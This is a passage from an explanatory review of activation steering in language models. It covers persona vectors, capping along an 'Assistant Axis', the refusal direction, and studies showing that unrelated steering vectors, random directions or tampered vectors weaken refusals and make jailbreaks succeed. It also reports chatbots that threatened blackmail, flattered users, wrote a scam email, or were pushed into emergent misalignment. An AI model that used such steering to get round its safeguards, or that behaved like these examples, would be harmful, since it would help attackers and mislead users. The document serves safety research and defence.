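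Prompts are least reliable when the user is trying to get around them. An instruction never to mention a subject sits in the same text as the user's words, and a clever user can often talk the model out of following it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), which introduced the RePS method, found that suppressing a concept by steering the model's activations withstood prompt-based attacks that broke defences written into the prompt.

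## Keeping a chatbot's persona stable

Companies want a chatbot to keep the same character throughout a conversation. Safety researchers want this too, because a chatbot that slips into another character may do things it was trained not to do. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on an alter ego called Sydney, declared its love for users and threatened blackmail. More recently, for a short period, xAI's Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites both episodes and introduces a method for measuring and adjusting single traits, such as sycophancy. Five months later, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tried to keep the whole character stable.

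### From a written description to a vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, and software can build one from a written description of the trait. "Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models" focuses on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up) in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

*Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how to compute a vector for evil. Someone supplies the trait's name and a description, roughly "clear, harmful intent toward others". From these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 40 neutral questions, including one about how to treat animals, and pairs of opposing system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". The target model answers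 each question ten times under each prompt. With the evil prompt it might say that animals should suffer, and with the other that people should be kind to them. The software then computes the vector from the averaged differences, as in the formality example.

The researchers tested the vectors by adding them to the models. The evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made them invent information.

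The method requires a model that will produce answers showing the unwanted trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested it on 53 traits in two other open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to give any evil answers, so there were none to average. A vector taken from a fine-tuned variant did work in the original model, although some refusals still appeared in its written reasoning. A developer can therefore work around the refusals, but a failed extraction is not evidence that the model lacks the trait.

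A persona vector may stay useful as the model's training continues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that the vectors remained informative across checkpoints and later training stages, though it focused on cases where steering had worked.

### Monitoring conversations and checking training data

A persona vector can also serve as a probe. Anthropic gave two models system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and measured how far each prompt moved the activations along the vector before the model began its answer. Higher readings tended to precede answers that showed more of the trait. A company could use this to warn users that a chatbot is probably flattering them. However, these prompts asked for the trait more or less openly, which makes it easier to detect than a habit of flattery that nobody requested.

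The same measurement can show what a set of training examples is likely to do to a model's character. The model answers each training question itself, and the software compares its answer with the one in the dataset:

projection difference = mean [ v̂·h(dataset's answer) − v̂·h(model's own answer) ]

If the dataset's answers have an average sycophancy reading of 5 and the model's own answers average 2, training on the dataset will probably make the model more sycophantic. Differences like this were good predictors of the traits each of the researchers' datasets would produce.

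Anthropic then tried the method on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Training on the samples with the highest differences produced more of the trait than training on random samples, and training on those with the lowest usually produced less. This held even after another model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining samples looked harmless to people. Requests for romantic or sexual role play scored high for sycophancy, while answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination.

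Screening training data is probably the easiest use of persona vectors for a company to adopt. The company can drop the worst samples before training and release a model that needs no steering, but it has to know which traits to look for.

### Why adding the unwanted trait can prevent it

A company sometimes needs to train a model on data that harms its character. Training a model on one narrow fault can cause broader ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic's team produced this effect deliberately. For example, after they trained models on wrong answers to maths questions, the models showed evil, sycophancy and hallucination in other conversations.

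Subtracting the persona vector whenever the trained models run reduced the unwanted traits but also made the models less capable. The researchers got better results by adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering.

A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the training answers fit best when the activations have an evil reading of 3, while the original model's reading is 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce a reading close to 3. If the software adds 3 throughout training, the reading already fits, and training has no reason to change the weights in that direction. When the software stops adding the vector, the reading returns to 0. In general, if r is the reading that the weights produce, α the amount added and r* the value that fits the data, then training pushes r + α towards r*, so that

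r ≈ r* − α

Real training can fit the data in many other ways, but this simple account also explains a later result. If the data are harmless, r* is just the model's usual level of sycophancy, so adding the vector during training should leave the model less sycophantic than before. Chen and Arditi (2025) found this in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical data that did not encourage bad traits. Sycophancy and hallucination both fell from their usual levels to about zero.

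Anthropic compares the method to a vaccine. The comparison is loose, because a vaccine provokes a defensive response, while the added vector mainly removes the need for a change in the weights.

### What the two timings cost

Chen and Arditi compared the two timings of steering on an ordinary commercial task, teaching a model new facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts that were newer than its original training, each phrased as 20 different exchanges. The new training also made the model more likely to invent answers. For each kind of steering, they found the strength that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100.

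| | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge (MMLU test) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | about 6% | Original level |
| Trained without steering | 93% | Little changed |
| Steered after training | 37% | Substantially worse |
| Steered during training | 79% | Little changed |

Steering after training reduced the model's accuracy on newly learned facts by 56 points, while steering during training reduced it by 14. A company that trained a model on its product catalogue would still notice the smaller drop.

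Preventative steering also leaves its effect in the weights, so it has the permanence of a concept edit.

MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, so a steady score doesn't show whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (November 2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy, then measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The table compares training without steering to training at the highest steering strength.

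| | Hallucination vector | Sycophancy vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 22% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 4% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% → 6% | 48% → 48% |

The hallucination vector made all three models much safer on this test, apparently as a side effect. The hallucination data seem to have weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have counteracted this. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and results conflicted across tests. In the larger Qwen model, HarmBench showed no change, but compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.1 points in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed all of these changes.

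Preventative steering also reduced the traits less than earlier results suggested. Training had raised trait scores to between 89% and 100%. At the highest steering strength, sycophancy fell to 28% in Llama but only to 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models, and hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three. One possible reason is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all layers. Tang and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

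### Mapping the space of personas

Persona vectors deal with one named trait at a time, but a chatbot can depart from its usual character in ways nobody has listed. Lu and colleagues therefore mapped many characters at once in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. The models answered 240 questions under every prompt, for 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer adopted the role. The researchers kept roles with at least ten suitable answers and averaged the activations for each role.

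The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the strongest direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The models' ordinary helpful character, which the researchers call the Assistant, sat almost at the professional end. To measure this more directly, they subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average of the Assistant's answers and called the result the Assistant Axis.

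Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. When pushed away from the Assistant end, Qwen in the role of a debugger introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, instead of giving its own name. Stronger pushes often made models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

The axis seems to exist before the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Adding it to models without that training made them describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

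### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift is movement away from the Assistant end during a conversation. To study it, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The chatbots stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, and mostly stayed there when helping with writing. They drifted in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They moved furthest after messages that revealed emotional distress or pressed them to describe their inner experience, while requests for checklists and technical explanations kept them near the Assistant end.

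The latest message mattered most, although the word "drift" suggests a slow accumulation. That message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. A practical question can therefore bring a model back to its usual persona quickly.

A chatbot's persona may also be less stable during coding than these short conversations suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used real work sessions with coding agents, which can run for thousands of steps. They interrupted copies of one long session with personal questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh conversation, models usually said they had no preferences. After the session, one answered "Python" and praised its instant feedback. On a four-point scale of Assistant-like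 style, 17 of 23 models dropped by at least 0.3 points compared with a control text of the same length. Having a favourite language is harmless, and the study doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues because it measured style instead of position on the axis.

### Capping instead of pushing

Constantly pushing a model towards the Assistant end would also alter answers that needed no correction. Lu and colleagues instead set a minimum reading, τ, and raise only the activations that fall below it:

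h' = h + max(0, τ − v̂·h) v̂

Suppose the direction from the formality example were the Assistant Axis, and τ were 4. An activation with a reading of 2 would rise to 4, and one with a reading of 8 would not change. The researchers call their method activation capping, although it sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses both lower and upper limits to discourage models from exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

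Capping worked best with a floor near the Assistant's average activation. Some ordinary Assistant activations must fall below that average, so capping changes those as well as rare extremes. Capping also had to cover several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a harmful character. Lu and colleagues report that capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, but Anthropic's announcement of the same work gives a reduction of roughly 50%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, another DeepLearning.AI summary, supports the lower figure, reporting that the rate of harmful replies fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama.

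Capabilities held up well on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen's mathematics score rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's emotional intelligence score from 83.1% to 84.1%. The researchers used these jailbreaks and capability tests to choose their settings, so new tests might give slightly worse results.

Capping halved harmful replies without a measurable loss of ability, which is a good result for such a simple change. But a third or more of the jailbreaks still worked. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful replies to the harmful questions at most 4.5% of the time, so capping left them far from their normal level of safety.

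Lu and colleagues also replayed several troubling conversations with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user believed they had awakened a conscious AI and mentioned their family was worried. Uncapped Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." The capped model answered more cautiously and did not encourage the belief. In another, uncapped Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. A company offering a companion app would want these changes, but a few selected conversations can't show how often capping would produce them.

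A floor that suits English may not suit other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) built a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the Spanish axis scored 0.91 against the English one and the Swahili axis scored 0.38. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary state lay below the English floor. Capping would therefore alter even its normal answers, especially in languages with little text online. Yoo and colleagues did not test how this would change the answers, so a company would need to check before using one floor worldwide.

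### No known use in a product

There is no public evidence that either persona vectors or activation capping runs in a deployed product. VentureBeat wrote, in *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, that Anthropic had suggested it would use persona vectors to improve future versions of Claude. In the sentence VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic said only that they give researchers "some handle" on how personalities arise and change. Anthropic offers a public research demonstration of capping, and Lu and colleagues describe making capping ready for production as an open challenge. They tested neither the largest commercial models nor models trained to reason at length.

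A lack of evidence that companies use these methods is more informative for capping than for checking training data with persona vectors or steering during training. Capping has to run with the model, so it might eventually appear in technical documents or engineers' accounts. A company could use the other two methods without leaving anything for outsiders to see.

### Does a stable persona mean safe conduct?

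The safety argument for capping depends on a model behaving well as long as it remains the Assistant. Lu and colleagues tested part of this by asking Qwen to play a role and then asking it a harmful question. The further its first answer lay from the Assistant end, the more often its second answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. Still, models near the Assistant end very rarely answered these questions harmfully, which is the best evidence for the argument.

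A reading in the normal Assistant range does not guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. In one of the paper's own conversations, a jailbreak had turned Qwen into a broker of illegal information. After several ordinary how-to questions, its reading returned to the normal range, but when the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs. Practical questions also keep a model near the Assistant end, so an attacker who broke a dangerous task into dry technical steps might never cause any drift.

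Restoring the reading may not restore the behaviour either, so a developer can't treat a normal reading as proof of normal behaviour. Ding, Yu and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a coding session. The reading recovered, but the model's answers became slightly less Assistant-like, by 0.24 points on their scale. This was a small test of ordinary steering at one layer, and Lu and colleagues had already found that capping needs several layers. Adding a short scripted exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual style in nearly every model tested.

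A model's self-description can also differ from its behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models during questionnaires about risk and during risky tasks. They found that largely separate directions controlled the models' self-reports and their behavior. A model could therefore keep describing itself as a careful assistant while taking more risks, which is one reason to study honesty vectors and emotion vectors as well as personas.

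The usual persona may itself include traits that cause trouble in a model that acts on its own. Zeng and colleagues studied nine traits of such agents in two models, and both models showed all nine before any steering. The traits included "ethical" and "collaborative", but also "autonomous" and "opportunistic". Capping would not remove the last two, because a model that shows them is still within its usual persona.

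## Tuning refusals, and how other steering vectors weaken them

Refusing harmful requests is part of a chatbot's usual persona, but companies often want to adjust it separately. A model that refuses too little may help someone commit fraud, while one that refuses too much turns away people with ordinary questions. Because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, even a low rate of wrong refusals affects many people. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a model that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests turns away about ten innocent users for every harmful request it receives. Some models do much worse. In *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-7B refused 18 of 100 harmless prompts.

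Some vendors also want more refusals. The legal assistant described earlier, for example, should refuse a request for a recipe, even a harmless one. Steering seems well suited to both increasing and reducing refusals because the vendor can adjust its strength. But steering vectors with no apparent connection to refusal can also change how often a model answers harmful requests.

### How researchers found the refusal direction

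In June 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that one direction largely controlled refusal in 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Repeating this at every layer and at several tokens just before the answer gave them many candidate directions. They tested the candidates on separate instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

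Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally listed things like flexibility and reduced back pain. With the direction added, it declined to answer because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction has the opposite effect, so people who have the files of an open-weight model can stop most of its refusals.

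In the yoga answer, the model justified its refusal with a false claim about danger, so the direction may carry information about harm as well as the decision to refuse.

### Several directions that act like one dial

In a 2025 study summarised in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate one for refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. Also in 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal.

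Models also refuse for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is too vague to answer or a user asks a chatbot what it had for breakfast. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matching directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most pairs in Gemma-2-9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to 0.

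Steering along any of the directions mostly made the models refuse everything, so the choice of direction had little effect on which requests they refused. The researchers tested this on 100 prompts that deserved a refusal and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Steering Gemma along the direction for incomplete questions raised refusals to 92% in the first group and 94% in the second. The direction for help with crimes raised both to 100%. These were strong settings, but wanted and unwanted refusals also rose together at weaker ones.

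The wording of the refusals did change with the direction. Directions from vague questions produced short expressions of confusion, while directions from safety refusals produced warnings about harm or the law. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues traced this to a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus more specialised features that affect the style.

The single-direction account is therefore incomplete but still useful. With the safety direction suppressed, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests, which one direction can't explain. However, whichever refusal direction a vendor adds, it works roughly like a single dial for how much the model refuses, and the vendor can't use it to select which topics the model refuses.

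### Refusing only chosen topics

The choice of topic then depends on a gate, as in Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering. If the legal assistant's gate fails to classify a question about a tenancy agreement as legal, the steering will push the model to refuse a paying customer.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested how much a gate limits side effects. Their benchmark covers seven areas, including harmful answers, bias, invented facts and social behaviours such as flattery. They steered three small models towards a change in one area and measured what happened in the others. To combine the unintended changes into one number, they used

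entanglement = √[ (1/N) × Σ (score with steering − score without)² ]

where N is the number of tests outside the area they were steering. If three tests don't move and a fourth moves by 20 points, entanglement is √(400/4) = 10. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones. It also removes the sign, so an accidental improvement raises the number as much as an accidental harm.

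The gate usually helped. When the researchers deliberately steered models towards answering harmful requests, gated steering worked as well as the strongest ungated version and had fewer side effects. Gated steering did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the gate's threshold, so the gate opened too often. In Llama-3.1-8B, gated steering against one kind of hallucination still left the model partly jailbroken and more openly biased. These experiments show that a gate can fail when the prompts it should separate look alike, though they didn't test a topic rule like the legal assistant's.

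By default, Siu and colleagues also take a simpler precaution, discarding any vector that changes the model's answers to neutral prompts too much. Without this check, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled.

### Vectors for unrelated traits

A vendor can change a model's refusals by accident while steering something else. In a March 2026 study, Li and colleagues built vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, using the averaged-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues. They chose traits with no explicit link to refusal, then steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave them 100 harmful requests.

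On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. The changes were larger when the request included one of two simple jailbreaks. One forbids the model to apologise or refuse, and the other makes it start its answer with a set sentence. With these jailbreaks, some vectors raised the attack success rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

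Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models more willing to answer, as one would expect of a more agreeable model. But a company couldn't have predicted the effects of some other vectors from the names of their traits. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to jailbreak, and so did one for opposing LGBTQ rights. The latter also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so it would be hard to call it a safety improvement, even setting aside the opinions it promotes.

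### The geometry of the side effect

Li and colleagues propose that the vectors overlap with the refusal direction. The formality vector from earlier, v = (3, 0, 4), can illustrate this. Its length is 5. Suppose the same model has a unit-length refusal direction r̂ = (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of the two vectors is −1.8, so their cosine similarity is −1.8/5 = −0.36, which means the formality vector points partly away from refusal.

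Now suppose a harmful request produces the activation h = (2, 5, 1), and the model refuses whenever the reading along r̂ is above 1.5. The reading is −1.2 + 4 = 2.8, so the model refuses. In general, steering changes this reading by

r̂·h' − r̂·h = α(r̂·v)

With a strength of 0.5, the change is 0.5 × (−1.8) = −0.9. The reading falls to 1.9 and the model still refuses. Suppose a weak jailbreak lowers the reading by 0.7. Used alone, it also fails, because the reading is still 2.1. Together they lower the reading to 1.2, and the model answers. The formality vector looked harmless on plain requests, but it let a jailbreak succeed that would otherwise have failed. Reversing the vector to make the text more casual would raise the reading to 3.7, making the model harder to jailbreak but also more likely to refuse harmless questions near the threshold.

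Real models have thousands of dimensions and no single threshold, so Li and colleagues checked the idea statistically. For each vector, they measured how quickly attack success rose with steering strength, then compared this with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction:

rise in attack success per unit of strength ≈ a + b × cos(v, r̂)

The pattern was clearest for the jailbreak with the set opening sentence. There, the overlap explained at least 85% of the variance in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The slope b was negative in those five models, as the account predicts, and within the Qwen family it became steeper with size. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it was −193, so two vectors whose cosine similarities differ by 0.1 would differ by about 19 points of attack success for each unit of strength.

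This would give companies a cheap way to screen vectors, since computing a cosine takes almost no time. The causal evidence is weaker, though. If overlap does the damage, removing it should undo the damage. In the example, subtracting the overlapping part gives

v − (r̂·v)r̂ = (3, 0, 4) + 1.8 × (−0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.92, 1.44, 4)

This vector no longer changes the refusal reading but keeps 87% of the original push towards formality. When Li and colleagues made the same correction to their real vectors, the average change in attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. For Qwen 14B under the set-sentence jailbreak, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

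The overlap predicts most of the variation between vectors, but removing it fixes less than a quarter of the problem. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on other directions that the correction misses, as the work on several directions implies, or later layers may rebuild the part that the correction removed. If the first explanation is right, overlap with the measured refusal direction partly indicates overlap with the others, so it would be more useful for screening vectors than for correcting them.

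### Random directions and harmless features

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because vectors with almost no overlap can also weaken refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models in random directions. The models answered none of the harmful requests without steering and 1% to 13% with it, depending on the model and the prompt.

In their larger test, the researchers tried 1,000 random vectors on each of 100 harmful requests. On average, a vector made Llama-3.1-8B answer a request 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8% of the time. The researchers had picked steering strengths that left general abilities nearly intact, and Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by less than 1%.

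Steering with features from Goodfire's sparse autoencoder was about as harmful as steering with random directions. Of 1,000 features, 817 made Llama answer at least one of the 100 requests. The worst, labeled as concerning modal verbs such as "might", made it answer 35. The researchers also tried a "brand identity" feature, which a marketing team might reasonably have chosen, through Goodfire's public service at the default settings. It led the model to say it wouldn't write a scam email and then write one asking for someone's social security number.

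Screening the features would be difficult. A feature that made the model answer requests from one category, such as fraud, was often no more likely than usual to do so in another category. Passing a test on a short list of harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence that a feature is safe. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, so the screening test suggested by Li and colleagues' results would have missed them.

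The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Vectors for traits like sycophancy come from contrasts in the model's own behaviour, and can easily share a large component with refusal. By contrast, a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, like Llama's, typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any other. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that steering along such a direction disturbs the computation that leads to a refusal instead of cancelling its result. Steering the early and middle layers did much more damage than steering the late ones, which supports this explanation.

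The effect also seems to depend on how many tokens are steered. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), random directions at right angles to the refusal direction changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points. That study steered only two tokens, while the model processed the prompt. Korznikov and colleagues steered nearly every token of the prompt and the answer, which is much closer to how a product would use steering.

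Their result also creates a problem for experiments that use a random vector as a placebo. If the placebo weakens refusals, a steering vector that does no worse may still be unsafe. Researchers also need to compare the steered model with the unsteered one.

### The price of a more obliging product

Because random vectors have no commercial use, Xiong and colleagues tested two kinds of steering that a business might want. One made models refuse fewer harmless requests. The other made them answer in JSON, a format other software can read. In both cases, the developer controls the steering and the attacker can only send messages. The researchers built the vectors from harmless examples and applied them to every conversation.

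Both vectors worked as intended. Gemma-7B's refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON answers rose from 69% to 81%. But all three models in the study also became more likely to answer harmful requests. The most striking case was Llama-3-8B, where steering fixed a minor problem but greatly increased the danger. Its refusals of harmless prompts fell from 2% to zero, while the share of plain harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 38.5%.

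The JSON vector has nothing to do with safety, but it still raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B. Xiong and colleagues trace this to the first few words of the answer. Safety training teaches models to open with phrases like "Sorry, I can't", and a model that starts this way usually goes on to refuse. A JSON answer opens with a bracket instead. Consistent with this explanation, the steered and unsteered models' word probabilities differed most at the start of the answer.

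Automated jailbreaks, which keep rewriting a request until the model answers it, also became more effective. One succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, about 89% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the compliance vector. Success rates rose less for two other attacks, each tested on only 50 requests.

In their 2026 conference paper *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé reached a similar conclusion. Later work cites the paper as further evidence that steering can make models easier to jailbreak.

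Most of these experiments used models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Steering can also make newer models give harmful answers, at least with a more dangerous kind of vector. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived a vector from a version of Qwen3.5-27B that had learned to write insecure code. The original model almost never gave harmful answers, but with the vector added, it gave them in all 16 categories tested, including ones unrelated to programming. Few companies would build a vector from insecure code on purpose, but some might buy or download one without knowing how it was made.

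Sharing steering vectors creates another risk. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that someone can tamper with the examples used to create a vector so that it appears harmless but weakens a model's safeguards.

### Side effects beyond refusal

Steering can also disturb behaviours other than refusal. In Siu and colleagues' benchmark, the largest unintended changes were in moral and political judgements and in social behaviours, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation. The worst decline in social behaviour was 76%. Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2%.

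The direction of these changes depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Steering models to answer harmful requests made them more sycophantic, but it also had an apparent benefit, as two of the models became less likely to distort an opinion when asked to rephrase it. Such findings make it hard to give developers a short list of side effects to look for.

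### Repairing a vector after building it

The best reply so far is *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026) by Li and Kasneci, two of the researchers who had documented the problem. They argue that the harmful part of a steering vector is mostly separate from the useful part. Their method, constrained ablation for safe steering (CAST), finds and removes the harmful part. Conditional activation steering is also abbreviated CAST, but it controls when a vector is applied, whereas constrained ablation changes the vector itself.

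The correction uses the same subtraction as before:

v* = v − (r̂·v)r̂

This time, though, r̂ isn't the refusal direction measured in 2024. An optimisation program searches for whichever direction makes the corrected vector safest, subject to two limits:

minimise the loss of refusals on harmful requests, provided that
(1) the trait changes almost as much as it did with the original vector, and
(2) refusals of harmless requests don't increase.

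When a candidate breaks one of the limits, the program gives that limit more weight in the next step. When a candidate satisfies the limit, the program lowers that weight so the search can focus on safety again.

Both limits are necessary. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the second one raised refusals of harmless requests by 13 points. Dropping both raised them by 50 points, because the program was in effect making the model safer by having it refuse nearly everybody.

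Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three traits, including power-seeking, in three models. They measured attack success for plain requests and for six kinds of jailbreak. The worst case in the table is the highest success rate for any combination of trait and request type.

| | Unsteered | Steered | Measured refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
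| Qwen2.5-7B, worst case | 43.5% | 63.5% | 61.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, average | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, worst case | 20.6% | 59.5% | 35.9% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, worst case | 4.7% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 8.3% |

On average, the repaired vectors left both Qwen models slightly safer than without steering, and Llama nearly as safe. The repair also worked against three jailbreaks that were not used to find the direction. Across the strengths tested, no jailbreak did more than 4.6 points better against a repaired model than against the unsteered one.

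The repair also preserved most of the vectors' intended effect on behaviour. Compared with the original vectors, this effect was on average slightly larger in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, and 88% as large in Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed, while refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose by about 4 points at most.

This is strong evidence that steering doesn't have to make a model easier to jailbreak. The repair can remove a weakness that a steering vector added, but it leaves most of the weaknesses the model already had. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-14B still answered 20.3% of harmful requests after the repair, almost exactly as many as before steering.

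The program has to find a new direction for each vector, so a service with thousands of features would need thousands of repairs. Its search compares only the first four tokens of answers to harmful requests, where refusals usually appear, so it might miss a model that opens with a disclaimer and then complies, as Llama did with the "brand identity" feature. Li and Kasneci did check whether the answers were harmful in their final tests, so this is less worrying for the vectors they studied. Nobody has yet reported using the repair on Goodfire's features or on random directions, where the damage seems to work differently.

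A second repair, published in October 2026, addresses steering that backfires on some inputs. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues measured how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in the steering vector along different directions. The part of a typical vector that lay along the most sensitive directions, which they call sharp directions, made up only 1% to 5% of its squared length. Steering with that part alone moved behaviour the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs, and on every input when the vectors were meant to strengthen refusal in Llama-3.1-8B.

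Subtracting the sharp part leaves a vector that points almost the same way as the original but steered better in all 25 text-generation tests. A company could use this method to make a refusal vector more consistent. It is less clear whether the method would stop a formality vector from weakening refusals, because it removes what makes a vector erratic, and a vector can weaken refusals consistently.

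Until someone tests these repairs on larger models and more kinds of vector, the most useful advice probably comes from Xiong and colleagues, who recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and attacking the steered model before release and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layer changes. This is manageable for a company with one fixed vector, but much harder for a service that lets customers combine features, because in the simple geometry above the vectors' effects on the refusal reading add up. If two vectors each lower the reading by 0.9, the model would still refuse with either one alone but would answer with both.

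## Rewriting facts and removing hazardous knowledge

A company can make a lasting change to a model by editing the model's weights. For a product, the aim may be to correct a single fact, such as the name of a company's chief executive, while for safety it may be to remove a whole field of knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Removal is much harder because it fails if anyone can find a way to get the knowledge back, whereas a correction works as long as the model gives the new answer when users ask for it.

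### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

The best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), grew out of an attempt to find where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle. They ran the model three times on each statement, recording its activations in the first run. In the second, they added noise to the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"), which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the first run. Restoring the activation at layer 15 for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points.

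MLP blocks contributed much more to this recovery than attention blocks. The researchers therefore proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers work like a lookup table. A weight matrix W in the block takes a key k identifying the subject and produces a value v = Wk carrying facts about that subject.

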